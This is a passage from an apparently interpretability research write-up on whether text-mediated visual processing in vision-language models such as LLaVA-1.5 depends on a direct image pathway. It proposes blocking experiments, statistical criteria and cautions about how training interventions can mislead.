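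If a blocked pathway works as soon as the block ends, it may have been inherited, or it may use shared heads that learned through the other pathway. Comparing early and late blocks is more useful because, if the pathway were purely inherited, we would not expect the timing of the block to matter.

### Does text mediation depend on the direct pathway?

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) studied a similar question in text-only models in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They tested whether the broader ability to learn from examples in the prompt depends on copying by induction heads, using 1-billion-parameter models and 41.7 billion tokens of text. For one model, they excluded from the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted, which was 31.7% of the total.

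By the end of training, this model was 66% less accurate than the ordinary one at repeating random sequences. But it learned tasks that require a new answer, such as completing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo", at about the same point in training as the ordinary model. It averaged 22.1% on 34 such tasks when the examples didn't contain the right answer, compared with 15.1% for the ordinary model.

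After 5,000 steps, a control model trained with the same number of tokens excluded at random repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, close to the ordinary model's 93.7%. The model trained without the copying signal reached 13.3%. So the loss of copying came from which tokens were excluded, rather than how many.

Strong copying is therefore not necessary for those tasks. But some copying remained, even in a stricter version that excluded 52.5% of the tokens, and it may still have helped. By contrast, Şahin and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues in which an attention pattern that follows sentence structure proved necessary for later grammatical ability.

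The equivalent experiment on LLaVA-1.5 would block the direct pathway throughout both training stages and track how the model handles the left-right scenes. An attention mask has the advantage of closing the link completely. But the transfer measure from the previous section would no longer work, because all visual information would have to pass through the question's words. Transfer would therefore be close to 1 as soon as the model could distinguish the images.

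The researcher can use the average of $E$ instead, which is the change in the logit difference after patching the question's tokens. To show that text mediation doesn't depend on the direct pathway, the experiment should meet four conditions:

1. $E$ reaches half its final value at about the same step in the blocked and ordinary runs.
2. The final values of $E$ and the final accuracies are similar.
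3. The information passes through the same layers and mostly the same heads, with as much overlap as between two ordinary runs.
4. Accuracy falls to chance when the researcher also blocks the question's words from the image during testing. Anything above chance would reveal a leak.

Suppose five ordinary runs reach the halfway point at steps 768, 768, 1,024, 1,024 and 1,280. Five blocked runs, with the same seeds in the same order, reach it at 768, 1,024, 1,024, 768 and 1,280. The average delay is 0, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±225 steps. If the researcher decided in advance to ignore delays of less than 256 steps, the spacing of the checkpoints, these results would meet the first condition. With only the first two pairs, the average delay would be 128 steps, with an interval of about ±1,600. That delay would not be statistically significant, but the lack of significance would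 be very weak evidence of independence.

If text mediation formed earlier in the runs with the direct pathway blocked, it would not depend on that pathway, and the two would probably be competing. A delay would be ambiguous, because the block might have slowed learning in general. If the control runs with random blocks showed no such delay, it would be more likely that the direct pathway helps text mediation form.

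The researcher could then repeat the blocked runs using a frozen copy of the finished connector from an ordinary run. If the delay disappeared, the direct pathway had probably helped by making the image tokens easier to read. Singh and colleagues (2025) used similar reasoning when they took a layer from a model that had learned recall and put it into a model that was struggling to learn copying.

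Even a clear finding of independence would apply only to training on images. Vicuna's earlier training on text has already produced attention heads that read earlier words directly from the final position, and the blocked run has those heads too. To rule out an earlier dependence, the researcher would have to repeat the experiment in a small model trained from scratch.

Five blocked runs and five controls, including all the measurements, would take about 2,740 GPU-hours, based on the estimates in the previous section. That is about two weeks on an eight-GPU machine, in addition to the time for the ordinary runs.

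### How interventions can mislead

A model trained with a pathway blocked may learn something that ordinary training never produces. Singh and colleagues (2024) forced an induction head to attend only to the wrong label, and the network still learned the task by copying both labels and subtracting the wrong one. With more than two possible labels, this circuit didn't form in ordinary training.

A VLM with a pathway blocked during training could develop a similar workaround, such as collecting a summary of the image in the first word of every question. It would then answer well through the question's words without having formed the usual text-mediated pathway. Blocking during training can thus create a new fallback, whereas a knockout on a finished model can activate one that already exists. The comparison of heads and layers therefore matters as much as accuracy.

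A clamp can also remove more than the researcher intended. Forcing one first-layer head to attend to the preceding token made little difference, but forcing all eight slowed learning severely. Singh and colleagues suspect that some of those heads had been helping with copying.

Clamping weights causes a different problem. When researchers froze a first layer taken from a finished model, the rest of the new model learned much faster if both models had started from the same random weights. The second layer has to learn where the first layer stores its information, and that location varies between runs. The researchers therefore clamped activations instead. Transplanting weights between LLaVA runs may be safer because every run starts from the same Vicuna model, but the connectors start from different random weights.

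Differences between seeds can look like effects of an intervention. Singh and colleagues' main findings held across five sets of starting weights, but in some runs 15 labels took no longer to learn than 10. Şahin and colleagues ran each condition once for their main results and checked them with two more seeds on different hardware and a larger 2.8-billion-parameter model. Researchers studying a VLM should pair each intervention run with an ordinary run that has the same starting weights and data order, and compare the two.

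A difference in routing may also reflect only how much each model has learned. If a blocked run reaches 80% accuracy at step 2,000 and an ordinary run reaches it at step 1,000, the researcher should compare those two checkpoints, and also compare both runs at step 2,000. Comparing the runs only at equal accuracy would hide the delay, which may be the effect that scaffolding predicts.

Results from small models may not carry over to large ones. Singh and colleagues trained each of their models in about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop, and Muşat and colleagues' mathematical analysis covers only one head per layer. Salazar and colleagues found the same dominant routes in Qwen3-VL from 4 to 32 billion parameters, which is encouraging, but those routes could develop differently during training in models of different sizes. It makes sense to try all five interventions in a small VLM first, then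 repeat the most informative one in LLaVA-1.5-7B.
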